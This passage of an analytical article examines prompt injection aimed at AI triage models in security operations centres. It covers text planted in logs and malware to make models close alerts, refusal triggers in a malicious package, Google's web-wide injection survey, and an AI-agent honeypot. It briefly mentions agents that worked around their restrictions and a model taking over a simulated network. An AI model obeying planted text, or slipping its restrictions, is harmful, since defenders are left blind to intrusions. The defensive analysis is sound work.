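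Concern is most justified where a SOC gives its model real authority. An attempt takes almost no effort, and a successful one may leave only a closed alert that nobody has a reason to reopen. The lack of reported damage would then be little evidence that the danger is small.

That argument has limits, though. Ransomware groups reveal themselves when they demand payment, and investigators then go back through the logs. If planted text were already behind many of these intrusions, some investigators should have come across it. They could still have missed it if the SOC didn't keep a record of what the model read, or if nobody asked why the model had closed an alert.

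### Why Talos and ESET expect attempts but not disaster

Fetterman of Talos thinks malware authors are right to assume that defenders use AI, but that defenders would be wrong to respond by removing it. He recommends building the tools so that they always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. ESET expects attackers to target any technology that could affect their chances of success. It therefore advises against letting any model decide alone that code is safe, and recommends that other models, conventional tools and people check its answers.

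Cisco and ESET both benefit if customers believe that AI tools are worth having but need expert support. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security software with AI in it. ESET's article ends by recommending managed detection and response, a service ESET sells in which outside experts watch a customer's network. But David C gives similar advice on behalf of a government body. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what a system can do, and warns customers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the job may not suit a language model.

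David C also passes on the rule that when a model reads text from somebody, the model's privileges should drop to that person's. An anonymous outsider who types a username at a login prompt has no right to close a SOC's alerts, so a model that has read the username shouldn't be able to close them either. Few SOCs that bought a model to reduce their workload would accept that. A weaker version would let the model close an alert only when records the intruder could not have written support the decision.

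Fetterman's goal is also harder to reach than it may appear, because no way of marking the text guarantees that a model won't follow instructions in it. A sound design therefore has to include limits, enforced outside the model, on what the model can do, and it contains the danger only in SOCs that have built those limits. A company that gives an off-the-shelf agent broad permissions is still largely exposed, even if it knows that a safer design exists.

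### Whether attempts in logs are absent or unseen

All of these views fit the malware found so far. They differ more over logs, where no criminal attempt has been confirmed. Sceptics can take this as a sign that intruders aren't interested, but cases could also be going unseen because outside researchers can't search private logs.

Vendors that run triage agents for many customers are better placed to find such attacks, because they can examine what their models read. They would also gain publicity by announcing a real attack they had stopped. The lack of any well-known announcement is some evidence that such attacks are rare, or that vendors aren't finding them. It is weaker evidence that attacks using text that looks like an ordinary log entry are rare, because vendors could overlook that text as easily as the commercial filters did in Shah's tests.

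### How soon models will close alerts alone

At most about 17 per cent of the respondents in Kohgadai's survey let a model close an alert without a person. If that share stays low, planted text will usually have to mislead a person as well. Hutchins thinks marketing is driving much of the push for automation. He points out that the average time intruders take to reach a second machine was already falling before ChatGPT, although vendors argue that AI has made attackers so fast that only AI can keep up. Faster triage may not help much. If an organisation takes 30 minutes to contain an attack and the average intruder needs 29 to reach a second machine, the intruder will get there before containment even if the model triages the alert instantly.

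Others expect speed to matter more. The Talos Takes podcast episode *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, with Fetterman, discusses both groups of AI agents that worked around their restrictions and newer attack tools built from such agents. Its description suggests that defenders may need to make faster decisions.

But SOCs have a reason to automate even if Hutchins is right about speed. He himself describes analysts overwhelmed by false alarms, which create a backlog that gives attackers time. Letting a model close the false alarms is an obvious remedy, and it doesn't require the organisation to contain attacks any faster. But it also gives the model the authority that would be most useful to an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

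Davis wants people to keep making the final decisions. He thinks the greater danger is that defenders will trust AI too much, especially junior analysts, who may find a well-written explanation hard to question. Bono's trial, in which analysts often accepted a false verdict, supports this concern. Davis doubts that attackers will do much that is new with AI, but his concern is still a reason to worry about planted text, because a SOC can keep human review and still let the model decide many cases in practice.

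### Whether models become harder to mislead faster than attacks improve

Hardly anyone expects a complete fix for prompt injection soon. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, calls it an "unresolved problem". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that companies can't solve it and move on. Google sells the models and applications concerned, so this admission doesn't flatter its own products.

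Models could still improve enough to make most attempts pointless. The newest ones did well in the tests described earlier, but mainly against attack text that was fixed in advance. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, attackers who adapted to a defence usually beat it. How fast intruders adapt may therefore matter more than how well a model scores against known attacks.

Refusal triggers may become more effective as developers make models more cautious. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes tests at JFrog, which sells software for checking packages. The researchers gave several models a malicious package from the Shai-Hulud campaign with a refusal trigger at the top. Anthropic's Claude refused in every setup they tried. Google's Gemini refused when they called it from a program, but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model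 all read the whole file and reported both the trigger and the malicious code.

Cohen concludes that the difference came from the guardrail, a separate safety layer that can cut off a model's answer, rather than from the model's skill. In some of the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the malware before the guardrail deleted its answer. The tests covered particular configurations in June 2026, and vendors can change their guardrails at any time. Still, the tests show that a more capable model isn't automatically a better scanner. Bianco reports a similar problem from Talos's comparison of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings, in which longer reasoning sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses.

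Defenders can deal with refusals more easily than with wrong verdicts, because a harness can detect that an answer is missing. Cohen, like ESET, recommends treating a refusal as a reason for further checks. Bianco wants SOCs to control the guardrails and lift specific ones for authorised work. That control would stop some refusals, but it wouldn't help against text that persuades the model to call an attack harmless.

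### Whether AI makes tailored text cheap

Most intruders might just copy someone else's comment if they had to write and test every message by hand, but language models could do that work for them. Cisco Talos recovered prompt logs from criminals' machines, and Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, found that the criminals were already using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos also reports that novices used AI to put together buggy malware. A planted sentence is easier to write than malware because it doesn't have to run.

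Hutchins doubts that AI is a bargain for criminals. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defences, and each attempt could use 100 million tokens, which Hutchins prices at $2,500 to $12,500. He puts the cost of each successful takeover at about $8,000 to $42,000, and argues that a criminal could hire several people for that. (He also notes that the model was still improving as it approached the token limit.)

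Testing planted text takes far less computing. Suppose an intruder tries 300 wordings ten times each, and each trial uses 3,000 tokens for the alert, the instructions and the verdict:

300 × 10 × 3,000 = 9 million tokens

At Hutchins's prices of $25 to $125 per million tokens, the whole rehearsal would cost $225 to $1,125, which is comparable to the price of a cheaper EDR killer. A smaller model would cost less. His objection is a good argument against letting AI run a whole intrusion, but a weak one against using it to prepare a few sentences.

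*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) provides some evidence on how often attackers use AI agents in live attacks. Reworr and Volkov set up a decoy SSH server for Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. They planted text in it to see which visitors would respond as a language model does, and timed each visitor's replies. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. Palisade Research later counted 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones among 16.6 million interactions.

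Such low numbers support Hutchins's view that AI agents are rare in mass attacks, where a simple script is faster and cheaper. They don't show how many attackers use AI to prepare. Someone could ask a model for a convincing username and then send it to thousands of servers with an ordinary script, and Palisade's tests would not identify the sender as an AI agent.

### What Google found on the public web

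In April 2026, Google published a search for prompt injection on ordinary web pages, one of the few attempts to measure it outside a laboratory. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that stores between two and three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. They worked in three steps:

1. They searched the pages for phrases common in prompt injection.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
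3. People checked the results.

Most matches in early searches came from articles and research about prompt injection. Many of the real attempts were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotions for a business or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. One page was meant to send AI readers to another page that never finished loading, which resembles the npm package whose author tried to fill a model's input with repeated text. Google found few attempts to steal data. It also found several attempts to make an agent delete files, but judged the simple example it published unlikely to work. Few attackers seemed to use the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

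The number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's snapshots also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because AI agents can now do more for an attacker who hijacks them and attackers' own agents are lowering costs.

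Both sceptics and people who worry about the danger can cite these results. Criminals had been slow to adopt published methods, but a search of a large collection of text did find attempts. That makes it more plausible that a similar search of company logs would find some, though perhaps mostly from pranksters and researchers.

SOCs can't use these figures as an estimate, however. A web page may reach shopping assistants, search engines and many other systems, and its author can profit by changing a recommendation. Text in a failed login can mislead only a defender's tools. Web pages also stay online where anyone can archive them, while a log record is private and may soon disappear. A SOC also needs to know the share of intrusions that contain planted text, not the share of pages. The web rate could be too high, since adding a joke to one's own website carries almost no risk, or too low,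 since most web authors aren't trying to hide a crime.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Better evidence could come from vendors, decoy systems and incident investigators. The table gives the results that each view would lead one to expect.

| Measurement | If the danger is overhyped | If it is underestimated | If attempts are common but containable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in customers' telemetry | Few, mostly tests and copied text | Many, including text tailored to a product | Many, mostly copied text |
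| Decoy systems with a model reading their logs | Planted text seldom arrives | Text arrives and often changes verdicts, even with precautions | Text arrives but works mainly on poorly designed systems |
| Reports on completed intrusions | Models make mistakes, but seldom because of planted text | Planted text explains a noticeable share of missed attacks | Some models are misled, but another check usually catches the mistake |

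Vendors could start by counting attempts to mislead their agents in the inputs those agents already receive. A useful count would give the number of records searched and exclude customers' own tests, which might otherwise badly inflate it. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in SOCs rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, but that 94.1 per cent were noise and 5.8 per cent were genuine risks. That count covers companies' use of AI in general, not attempts to mislead a defensive model. Unit 42 has published another partial precedent, a check of how many AI-related malware samples had reached its customers' computers. A similar check for planted text, in logs as well as files, would be more informative than another demonstration.

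An operator could also adapt Palisade's decoy by connecting a triage model to its logs. Running each suspicious record through the model with and without the planted text would show whether the text changed the verdict. The operator could set up two groups of decoys, only one of which openly advertised an AI security product. A higher rate of planted text in that group would suggest that intruders choose their targets deliberately. A low rate in both would be weak evidence about espionage groups, which have no reason to attack a random server.

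Incident reports would come closest to measuring actual harm. Investigators could record whether a model had read the relevant evidence, what verdict it gave and whether planted text had influenced it. The SOC would have to keep the model's inputs and outputs, which David C suggests logging in full. Even a few hundred cases would help. If Sophos had such records for all 661 cases in its 2026 report and found no planted text in any of them, the true share among similar cases would probably be below about 0.5 per cent. But vendors that investigate incidents and also sell AI agents would have to be willing to publish their own models' mistakes.
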